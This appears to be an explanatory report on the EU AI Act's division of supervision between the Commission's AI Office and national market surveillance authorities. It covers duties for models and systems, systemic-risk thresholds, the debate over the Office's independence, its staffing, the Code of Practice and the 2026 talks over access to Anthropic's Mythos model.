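# The EU AI Office and national authorities: how the European Union divides the supervision of AI

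## Models, applications and the authorities that supervise them

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties have taken effect in stages since then. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the whole text, includes the rule that the Act applies to a company outside the Union when someone uses its AI system's output in the Union. Another clause, reproduced in the legislation archive ETO AGORA, excludes military, defence and national security uses.

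Two levels of government enforce the Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the general-purpose models that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Mistral develop, through an internal department called the AI Office. Authorities in the 27 member states supervise most of the products that run on those models. In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, Marcelin (2026) calls this a hybrid and contrasts it with EU data protection law, where enforcement is national in principle and the authorities must cooperate on cross-border cases. The arrangement is a working case for studying whether states and an international body could divide the licensing of AI, although the EU supervises models and does not license them.

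### One model, three products

A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and companies can build it into many products. An AI system is the product that people use. In its FAQ on the Act, the European Commission quotes the law's explanation that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface, to become AI systems.

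Suppose a company trains a large language model. It adds a chat window and offers the result to the public as a chatbot. A second company pays for access to the same model and builds software that ranks job applicants. A third puts the model into a surgical device, where it warns the surgeon of danger to the patient. The underlying model is the same each time, but the legal position is different:

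| | Legal category | Main duties | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | General-purpose AI model | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data; safety duties if it is among the most advanced | AI Office |
| Chatbot from the model's own developer | AI system with transparency duties | Tell users that they are dealing with AI | AI Office |
| Hiring tool from another company | High-risk AI system (Annex III) | Risk management, logs, human oversight, registration | National authority |
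| Surgical device from another company | High-risk AI system (Annex I) | Largely the same, alongside medical device law | National authority |

The first company is the provider of the model because it developed the model and placed it on the market under its own name. Each of the three is the provider of its own system. A firm that buys the hiring tool and uses it on applicants is a deployer and has its own duties.

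The second company would rarely become a model provider by adapting the model to recruitment. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for model providers, a company becomes one when its adaptation uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original training. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the adaptation would need over 3.3 × 10^24 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

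The AI Act classifies systems by their use and models mostly by how much computation went into training them. *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that the drafters first built the Act around systems and the contexts in which people use them, then added a parallel regime for models after ChatGPT appeared. AI agents, which carry out actions as well as answering questions, can fall under both regimes because an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and also counts as a system. The European Commission therefore applies both sets of rules to agents and has created no separate category for them.

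### Duties for systems

The strictest rules for systems are outright bans. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and untargeted scraping of images from the internet to build facial recognition databases. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, applies from December 2026.

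Providers may sell high-risk systems only after meeting a set of requirements. A system can be high-risk under either of two annexes to the Act. Annex III lists uses in eight sensitive areas, including hiring, exam scoring, credit scoring and law enforcement. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices. An AI component of a product covered by these laws is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product law requires an outside check of the product. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, limited safety components to those intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A feature that only makes a surgical device more convenient to operate no longer qualifies.

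The provider of a high-risk system will have to run a risk management process, control the quality of its data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and register the system in an EU database. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced* gives the start dates in the political agreement behind the amendment as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The hiring tool and the surgical device in the example therefore already have a legal category, but the duties attached to it do not apply yet.

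The next tier down carries transparency duties. Chatbots must tell people that they are talking to a machine, and whoever publishes a deepfake must label it. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for these rules. The Act places no obligations on all other AI systems, which the Commission estimated would be 85% of the total when it prepared its proposal.

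### Duties for models

Article 53 of the Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the provider must:

- keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation, and hand it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own duties;
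- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

The second duty connects the Act's rules on models to its rules on applications. The maker of the hiring tool needs some information about the model inside to document its own product properly, and only the model's developer can supply it. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model is in the systemic-risk class. A provider can show compliance by following the voluntary 2025 Code of Practice or by persuading the Commission that another method is adequate.

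As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model above that threshold may still be too narrow to qualify, and one trained with less computation may be general enough.

Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page reproduces the definition, which is rather wide. It covers risks that are specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, that significantly affect the EU market because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society, and that can spread at scale through the products built on the models. In practice the European Commission has in mind chemical, biological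 and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. Providers must test these models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and misuse.

### How a model enters the systemic-risk class

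The European Commission's *Article 51* page sets out two ways a general-purpose model can be classified as having systemic risk. The first is to have "high impact capabilities", which a model is presumed to have once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the rule-of-thumb threshold for counting as a general-purpose model. The second is designation by the Commission, which can include a model below the 10^25 threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and it can consider the model's autonomy and access to tools.

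*Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that computation correlates with capability and risk, that developers can measure it early and that outsiders can verify it. The paper also calls it an imperfect proxy for risk, useful as a first filter that triggers closer scrutiny. The Act uses it in roughly that way, since the presumption can be challenged.

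According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the Act requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that the model will cross it. Providers usually learn this before the model crosses the threshold, because training on this scale takes a great deal of planning. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that, according to the Act's recitals (its explanatory preamble), providers are expected to know before development ends. Exactly when they know is less clear. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed to the Commission that the duty should begin when a company commits resources to the main training run, and asked for a clearer standard of how certain the company has to be.

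A provider can use the notification to argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The extra duties apply from the moment the model meets the threshold and end only when the Commission informs the provider that it accepts the argument, so a provider that stops complying while it waits for an answer takes a risk. If the Commission has designated a model as posing systemic risk, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months at the earliest, and only with new reasons. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can itself classify the model as posing systemic risk.

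The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. The drafters expected it to change, and the European Commission's *Recital 111* page calls it an initial threshold, to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission can change it through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, without a new law. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Reviewing the threshold was one of the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to anything and that tens of models were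 likely to pass the threshold within months.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) described the class as covering the most advanced models at the time, which came from a handful of companies. If the threshold for the class stays fixed while training runs grow, the class will include more and more models that are far from the frontier, and the AI Office will have to spread its attention across all of them or choose which ones to focus on.

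### Market surveillance and the bodies that do it

For AI systems, the Act uses the procedures of product-safety law, which already covers toys, lifts and medical devices. Before sale, the manufacturer must show that a product meets the rules. It does this through a conformity assessment, which it carries out alone or, for some products, with an independent organisation called a notified body. Once the product is on sale, a public authority can examine it, order the manufacturer to correct it and, if necessary, take it off the market. Product-safety law calls these checks "market surveillance".

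Each member state must appoint at least one notifying authority, which approves the outside bodies that carry out conformity assessments, and at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on the market. According to the European Commission's page *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, a market surveillance authority can demand documentation, data sets and source code, monitor systems remotely and impose penalties. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to it. A country with several market surveillance authorities must name one as its single point of contact for the public, the other member states and the EU.

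The AI Office supervises AI models and some AI systems, and the July 2026 amendment added to the systems it covers. Its acts are legally those of the Commission, not of an independent agency, so the Commission both promotes AI investment in Europe and enforces the rules for models. National authorities have no enforcement powers over models. If one of them is investigating a hiring tool and needs information about the underlying model, it can ask the AI Office to request that information on its behalf.

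The other bodies are smaller. The European AI Board has one representative from each member state and can only advise and coordinate. The Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office and the national authorities, and its alerts can lead the Commission to designate a model. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) names Jean Carberry as chair of the Board and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair of the Panel. An Advisory Forum includes companies, civil society and academics. The European Data Protection Supervisor is the market surveillance authority for AI systems that EU institutions use, and it can fine those institutions.

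### Supervision without a licence

The AI Act does not require developers to obtain a licence before training or releasing a model. A provider that notifies the Commission of a current or forthcoming model under Article 52 may release it without waiting for a reply. After that, the Commission relies on the provider's continuing duties and on its own enforcement powers, up to fines and a recall. The European Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes starting with "technical compliance dialogues" with providers and using the formal powers only if these are not enough.

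Providers have to give notice while a model is still in development, so the AI Office may learn of it months before the public does and can start asking questions. But the duties depend on "placing on the market", which means making the model available in the EU for the first time. The European Commission interprets this broadly to include offering the model for download or through a paid interface, building it into the provider's own app, and using it internally for work that is essential to a service for others.

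Certain high-risk systems need an outside conformity assessment before sale, which is the closest thing to a licence in the Act. Since July 2026, the Commission has been responsible for that assessment when the AI Office supervises the system. A company could therefore need the Commission's approval to sell an application, while the model inside it, even one in the systemic-risk class, went on the market after a notification.

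## 2021 to 2024: how the split was written into the law

The European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), published that April, was the first draft of the AI Act. It proposed to regulate AI systems by banning certain practices, setting requirements for high-risk systems and making chatbots disclose that they are machines. It had no rules for models and no AI Office. The draft left enforcement to the member states. Under Article 59, the European Audiovisual Observatory explained, each would designate authorities to apply the law. A European AI Board, chaired by the Commission, would coordinate them.

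Some early readers disliked the proposal's institutional arrangements. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (2021), a study of auditing under the proposal, found the Board's mandate unclear and the Commission's control over it significant, if not excessive. It also warned that national discretion could reproduce the fragmented enforcement of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. *Foundations for the Future* (2021) sketched an EU AI Agency independent of both the Commission and national institutions. The agency would have done foresight work, proposing new kinds of high-risk system for the law to cover, but would not have inspected companies.

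### ChatGPT and the negotiations

The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, according to European Sources Online's chronology. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier. The Council's text mentioned general-purpose AI but left the Commission to work out later how the high-risk rules would apply to it.

ChatGPT exposed a problem with a law that sorted AI by intended use. A chatbot can draft a letter or screen a job application, so neither it nor the model behind it has a single intended use. If the law regulated only finished applications, a company paying to use a model would be responsible for properties that only the model's developer could examine or change.

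The European Parliament was still writing its position and could respond. The version it endorsed on 14 June 2023 put duties directly on the providers of "foundation models", which the Act now calls general-purpose AI models. Parliament also wanted a European AI Office, set up as an independent EU body with its own legal personality. National authorities would still have enforced the law, while the Office coordinated them and monitored foundation models. Press accounts overstated this role. *European Commission prepares to launch Office for AI* (2024), a blog post relaying a report by the news site Euractiv, described the Office as a way to centralise the application of all the rules.

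The sharpest resistance came from France, Germany and Italy, which circulated a joint paper in November 2023 against binding rules for foundation models. They wanted the law to regulate applications and leave model developers to follow codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first. France was concerned for Mistral and Germany for Aleph Alpha, both young companies trying to catch up with American developers. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary, records that the lawmakers disagreed on several issues, including the Act's scope and how to enforce it.

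The negotiators reached a deal on the night of 8 to 9 December 2023. It imposed binding duties on every provider of a general-purpose model and further duties on the providers of the most advanced models. The three governments' idea survived in a weaker form, as the voluntary Code of Practice. Lawmakers introduced the model rules late in the negotiations, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents*. As a result, the Act keeps the national enforcement system proposed in 2021 and adds a second set of enforcement powers for the Commission.

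The European Commission set up the AI Office before the formal votes on the AI Act. Its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) took effect on 21 February and cited the urgency of preparing for the new law. Member states' representatives approved the Act unanimously on 2 February, after what Munch called "months of fierce negotiations" in *The European Commission establishes the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024). Parliament approved it on 13 March and the Council on 21 May, and it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July.

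The final AI Office is less independent than the one Parliament wanted, and in that respect The Conservative's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office Is Established* (2024) was right that lawmakers had scaled it down. But its powers grew. Parliament's Office would have monitored foundation models without being able to fine anyone, while the Commission, acting through the final Office, can fine a model's provider and order a recall.

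### Why one supervisor for models

Recital 162 of the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2024) justifies the Commission's role in a single phrase, saying it makes the best use of "centralised Union expertise and synergies". The fuller case for that role includes several arguments, some stronger than others.

The most practical reason for a single European team is expertise. People who can test a frontier model are rare, and AI companies pay them far more than governments do. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* that public authorities must compete for staff with some of the best-funded private companies in the world. One European team has a chance of recruiting enough of these people, whereas 27 national teams, several in countries with small administrations, would have had to divide the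 same few among themselves.

The most advanced models also came from only a handful of developers in 2024, so 27 national authorities would have been asking the same companies the same questions. Many more firms make hiring tools and medical devices, and many of them sell mainly in their own country, where a national authority is better placed to find and visit them.

A model also ends up in many products at once. If a developer removes a safety feature from its model, the change can reach a tutoring app in Portugal and a bank's help desk in Finland on the same day. An authority looking at either product would see only part of the effect, and two authorities could order the developer to make incompatible changes to the same model.

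The fear that 27 member states would interpret one law differently came mainly from experience with the GDPR. Under that law, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads on cross-border cases. Many large American technology companies chose Ireland. Novelli and colleagues complain that the Irish regulator interpreted the GDPR in a highly idiosyncratic way, and that the other authorities needed a binding dispute procedure to deal with the results. Christoph (2026) argues in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that having the Commission fine model providers directly avoids the fragmentation that slowed GDPR enforcement, where some national authorities lacked resources and applied the law inconsistently.

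In spring 2023, while the AI Act was under negotiation, Italy's data protection authority suspended ChatGPT, and its counterparts elsewhere in the EU did not follow. Novelli and colleagues treat this as a failure of coordination. It can also support the case for having many regulators, because one of them acted within months of the product's release and OpenAI made changes to get the service back. A single supervisor gives companies one answer, but its delays and mistakes affect the whole Union.

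### Article 88: exclusive powers over models

Article 88 of the Act gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V", which sets out the duties of model providers. The Commission must entrust this work to the AI Office but remains free to organise its own departments. Its powers range from demanding documents and testing models to restricting or recalling them.

A national authority that suspects that a model breaches the Act therefore cannot itself investigate the model's provider. It can ask the Commission to use its powers if this is necessary and proportionate for the authority's own work. The 2024 text does not oblige the Commission to agree and sets no deadline for an answer.

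Under Article 89, a company that builds on a model, such as the maker of a hiring tool, can complain to the AI Office that the model's provider has broken the rules. The complaint must set out the facts and name the provisions concerned. Ordinary users have no matching right, but the Act lets them complain to a market surveillance authority, which would then have to take the matter to the Commission.

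Member states keep some involvement through the European AI Board. The AI Office must consult the Board before evaluating a model and keep it informed of the steps that follow an alert from the Scientific Panel, but the Board cannot veto either the evaluation or those steps. The final Act also replaced the Commission as chair with a member state's representative. This made the Board more independent, as critics had wanted in 2021, but the new powers over models went to the Commission.

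### Article 75: systems built on models

Lawmakers still had to decide who supervises a product that contains a general-purpose model. Article 75 of the 2024 text covered three situations.

Its first paragraph gave the AI Office all the powers of a market surveillance authority to monitor and supervise systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a developer's own chatbot. According to recital 161, the aim was to avoid overlapping competences. Otherwise, a national authority might investigate a chatbot while the Commission was already examining the model behind it.

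The division depended on the identity of the company, not on risk. If a start-up rented the same model and offered a nearly identical chatbot, a national authority would supervise the start-up, even if its chatbot had more users. The paragraph also lacked the word "exclusive", which Article 88 uses for models. The recital suggests that lawmakers wanted supervision at EU level only, but a recital helps to interpret a law and cannot add a rule to it. A national authority could therefore have argued that it still had powers of its own over a chatbot that a company built on its own model. The July 2026 amendment replaced this paragraph.

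The second paragraph covers general-purpose systems that a deployer can use directly for at least one high-risk purpose. For example, one company might build an office assistant on another company's model, and an employer could use it to rank job applicants. If market surveillance authorities have good reason to think that such a system breaks the rules, they must cooperate with the AI Office to evaluate it and inform the Board and the other national authorities. The paragraph does not specify who leads the evaluation or what happens if the AI Office and the national authority reach different conclusions.

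The third paragraph applies when a national authority cannot complete an investigation because it lacks information about the underlying model. If the hiring tool ranked women lower than equally qualified men, for example, the authority could obtain the tool's documentation and data sets from its maker. But the cause might lie in the model, and the maker knows only what the model's developer has chosen or been obliged to share about it. The authority must first make all appropriate efforts to get the missing information. If it fails, it can send a reasoned request to the AI Office, which enforces access to the information and must pass it on without delay, and within 30 days at most.

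This procedure is of limited use to national authorities. The AI Office hands over the information that it considers relevant, so the national investigator depends on the Office's judgement of what matters. The Office also has up to 30 days to reply, while the national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures after a report of a serious incident with a high-risk system. The authority may therefore have to restrict a product before it learns whether the fault was in the model. The procedure also applies only to investigations of high-risk systems. For other systems, a national authority has to use the general request under Article 88, which has no deadline.

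National authorities still supervised many systems and could interpret the Act in 27 different ways. Novelli and colleagues regret that the AI Board, unlike its counterpart in data protection, cannot issue binding decisions in disputes between authorities. The Act has a partial substitute, borrowed from product-safety law. If a provider has not fixed a problem and an authority restricts its system on the national market, the other authorities have three months to object. If any of them objects, or if the Commission considers the restriction contrary to EU law, the Commission decides whether it was justified. The other member states must take similar action if it was, and the first must withdraw the restriction if it was not.

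That procedure starts only when an authority takes a measure, so no one can use it to object when an authority ignores a breach. Novelli and colleagues worry in particular about police use of facial recognition in countries where democracy is weakening. In those countries, the more likely failure is that a national authority takes no action against its own government.

### Is the AI Office independent enough?

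The AI Office has almost no separate existence in law. Springlex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* reproduces the Act's definition, under which the Office is a "function" of the Commission and every reference to it means the Commission. The Office sits inside the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CNECT), the Commission's department for digital policy, and follows its annual management plan. Under the European Commission's founding decision, the Office's officials would come from existing staff and its operating money from the Digital Europe Programme, which funds the spread of digital technology. Under the same decision, the Office must support the faster development and use of trustworthy AI and contribute to the Union's competitiveness.

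National authorities must meet a stricter standard than the AI Office. Article 70 requires the national authorities, which check products such as hiring tools, to act independently and without bias, and it requires governments to give them enough money and qualified staff. The article on the AI Office, which supervises companies such as OpenAI, is two sentences long and contains neither requirement.

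Novelli and colleagues make this criticism in the most detail. The Office has no legal personality and cannot issue binding decisions. It prepares decisions for the Commission to take, and outsiders may find it hard to learn what advice the Office gave or why. EU rules on access to documents allow the Commission to refuse a request to protect a company's commercial interests. This exception is broad because nearly every file concerns a company. They describe an alternative, a separate agency like the European Medicines Agency, with a defined mission, more distance from the Commission's political agenda and decisions that companies could appeal.

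The main legal reply is that the EU can give an agency only limited powers. Since its *Meroni* judgment of 1958, the EU's Court of Justice has allowed the delegation of clearly defined powers but not of wide political discretion. In 2014 the court upheld the EU securities regulator's power to ban certain trades because the law closely limited that power. On this basis, an AI agency could probably check paperwork and run tests. It is much less certain that it could decide a model's risks to society are too great for it to stay on the market, and a company facing a recall would have strong reason to challenge that power in court.

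Defenders can add that the Commission is accountable. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from governments. The Court of Justice can review every Commission decision under the Act and can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Members of the Scientific Panel may not take instructions from anyone when they advise the Office, although the Commission selects them and can decline to act on their alerts. These safeguards work best for a company that thinks the Commission has gone too far. They help much less if the Commission is lenient with a developer because it wants that developer to invest in Europe, which the Office's double task makes plausible.

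The practical arguments for placing the Office inside the Commission are better, at least for the first years. The Commission could create an internal office by its own decision, within seven weeks of the political deal. A new agency would have needed its own legislation, and then a seat, a director and a budget. Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, see coordination and policy coherence as the main considerations behind the Office's position. They call the Office a "quasi-agency", with some operational autonomy but no legal independence. The Commission also already enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and many AI products are now built into those platforms.

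That law also offers some evidence on whether a Commission department will confront powerful companies. Its duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and Christoph notes that the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. None of these early cases led to a fine in the first year. The team enforcing that law was larger than the AI Office's and had experience from competition cases, so the precedent is an encouraging sign that the Commission is willing to act, but weaker evidence that the AI Office has the capacity to do so.

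Novelli and colleagues also see risks in an agency. It could work against the Commission's strategy or become isolated from the rest of the EU administration. It could also reduce its workload by declaring that it is responsible only for "pure AI" and not for products that mix AI with other technology. They cite research showing that EU agencies deal mainly with their "parent" department in the Commission, which suggests that formal separation would give an agency less independence than its supporters hope. They think the most robust design is a hybrid, with an AI department inside the Commission and one or more agencies at arm's length from it.

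The Commission could address some of their complaints without a new institution by publishing the Office's contributions to its decisions, setting clear criteria for choosing outside experts and reading the exception for commercial interests narrowly. The conflict between promoting AI and policing it is harder to remove while one department does both. The founding decision allowed the Commission to revise the Office's design once the Act was law.

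## August 2025 to July 2026: the AI Office supervises models without enforcement powers

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission's powers to enforce them. During that year, the Commission could not fine providers that ignored their duties. The Commission said in its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* that it expected providers to "informally collaborate" with the AI Office's technical staff.

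Providers of the most advanced models still had to send the AI Office notifications and incident reports. If a report was vague or never came, the Office could only ask again.

### Models released before August 2025

Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring any model they placed on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* page. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*, a law firm's summary, gives the public summary of training content as an example. A developer must publish this summary as soon as it releases a new model, but has until August 2027 to publish one for an older model.

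According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the Commission does not require providers to retrain an older model or make it "unlearn" data if this is impossible, if information about the training data is unavailable, or if retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden. Providers must disclose and justify such gaps in their copyright policy and training summary.

The delay matters little for the most advanced models, because leading developers replace them so quickly that few people will still use a mid-2025 model in August 2027. It matters more for models that companies have built into products and do not want to change. For example, the maker of a hiring tool that runs on an older model cannot rely on the Act to get documentation from the model's developer until August 2027. The rules for high-risk systems apply to the tool from December 2027, so its maker will have four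 months to use the documentation.

### The Code of Practice

Much of the AI Office's supervision during this year relied on the voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts drew it up, according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. The code has three chapters, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter helps providers put in place the copyright policy that the Act requires. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk. Under it, they send the AI Office a framework for managing those risks and reports on their models.

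The Commission and the European AI Board have both judged the Code an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. In its FAQ, the Commission says that when it enforces the Act for signatories, it will focus on whether they follow the Code. It also allowed signatories some time to implement the Code in full, including the cybersecurity measures, and would treat them as acting in good faith in the meantime. Companies that do not sign must explain how they comply by other means, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's. They may also face more requests for information and access to their models.

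Euronews (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. Meta refused, saying that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops the Grok models, signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright.

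The European Commission listed 28 full signatories to the Code in April 2026 and 21 by that September. Eight had dropped off the list and one had joined, but none of the eight was a leading developer. The total is a poor measure of the Code's reach because many of the signatories are small firms far from the systemic-risk class. It matters more that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral all signed in full and that Meta did not. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list either.

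Meta's refusal to sign the Code had few consequences at first. The Commission had warned that companies outside the Code could expect more questions, but until August 2026 Meta could decline to answer them without risking a fine. Signatories did not risk fines before then either, and they can withdraw from the Code at any time.

### Technical compliance dialogues

The AI Office worked with providers mainly through technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff assess how a company is complying and help clarify what the rules require. The European Commission describes them as the Office's "first tool of choice" and says the dialogues held during the year were meant to improve how providers assess and reduce systemic risks. It planned to continue them after August 2026 and, if anything, intensify them.

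There is a reasonable case for starting without enforcement powers. The Code was new, methods for testing advanced models were changing quickly, and the Office was still recruiting people who understood them. A company may also be more willing to admit that one of its tests is weak when the admission cannot lead to a fine.

The drawback is that the company decides how much to reveal, and outsiders cannot tell whether the talks changed anything. The Commission gives no example in its account of a provider adding a test or delaying a release because of a dialogue. Such changes may have happened without being reported, since the Office treats what companies send it as confidential. The main evidence that the dialogues worked is therefore the Commission's own description.

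The signatories also meet as a group in a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, covered how information about how people use models could complement the tests that developers run before release. The Taskforce is useful for agreeing on what the Code means in practice, but it is a poor place to examine one company's failings because that company's competitors are present.

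### Staff and money

In May 2024, the Commission announced that the AI Office would have more than 140 staff when it began work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). The Office seems to have taken about two years to reach that number. In autumn 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported more than 125 staff and plans to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. In June 2026, the Commission's executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Over 40 of the staff worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds.

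Press reports soon gave a lower figure for the number of people who would examine models. On 28 July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 people. Two days later, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quoted a Commission official's figures of 145 staff in six teams, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance.

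The figures of 36, 38 and "over 40" probably all describe the AI safety unit, and a few departures or a different way of counting would explain the differences. The figure of about 140 covers the whole Office. According to the European Commission, the Office also has a unit for excellence in AI and robotics and works to promote AI in Europe, so most of its staff do not supervise models.

Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. That figure should be compared with the size of the safety and compliance teams, not with the 145. The two teams together had 72 people in July 2026, less than half of what Pour Demain recommended, and the compliance team also works on AI systems. Even with 38 more people, the two teams would have only 110.

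The 38 extra posts at the AI Office were still unfilled in summer 2026. Soares reported that the Commission had proposed them and that they still depended on the EU's 2027 budget, although McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, described the Office as already expanding by 38 people.

The AI Office has trouble recruiting, partly because of pay. Transformer found AI Office job postings with lightly taxed salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can earn millions. Hiring also takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The Office can hire only EU citizens and faces political pressure to balance nationalities.

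The AI Office's safety unit had no head until December 2025, according to *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Office was then still looking for a lead scientific adviser, although applications had closed a year earlier. The European Commission announced that it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to the post only as enforcement began in August 2026. The Office therefore had no lead scientific adviser for most of the year in which it was supposed to build its technical competence.

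The AI Office is usually compared with the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute reported about 250 staff in August 2025, around 90 of them technical. According to figures from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, cited by Transformer, the institute started with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the AI Office. The institute can pay more than normal civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. It has no equivalent of the AI Act to enforce, so its staff can concentrate on understanding models, while the AI Office also needs lawyers and people to write guidelines. The AI Office's technical team is still much smaller than the institute's, and at least two of its staff left for the institute in 2025.

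### The negotiations over Mythos

In April 2026, the American company Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos could outperform humans at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. It withheld the model from the public but gave a preview to selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair critical software before other models with similar abilities became widely available. The Next Web reported that the early group included about 40 vetted American companies and some government bodies, and that British financial institutions joined later. The UK AI Security Institute was also able to test Mythos, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

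No EU body was in the early group. Access to Mythos would have let the AI Office check Anthropic's account of the model's risks. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, helps protect European networks but does not supervise AI developers. It had a more immediate use for the model, which could find weaknesses in European software before attackers did.

The AI Office held talks with Anthropic but did not obtain its model, Mythos. On 6 May, the Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, answered questions in the European Parliament's internal market committee. *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* (LaCasse) reports that she said the Office's own analysis had found significant capabilities, and that other models would soon have them too. The Office had evidently learned something about Mythos without testing it. Anthropic declined to attend the hearing, reportedly because the invitation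 came at short notice.

MEPs from several political groups were unhappy with this. Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* records criticism of Anthropic's absence and doubts about whether the EU could defend itself. Sioli correctly replied that the Commission's enforcement powers, including access to models, would begin on 2 August, but the Commission could not use them in May.

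In the week after the hearing, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its own new cybersecurity model and said it had begun contacting member states. The offer was cooperative, and it was also good marketing while a competitor was refusing access. It gave European authorities a model with comparable uses, but they could not learn from it what Mythos itself could do.

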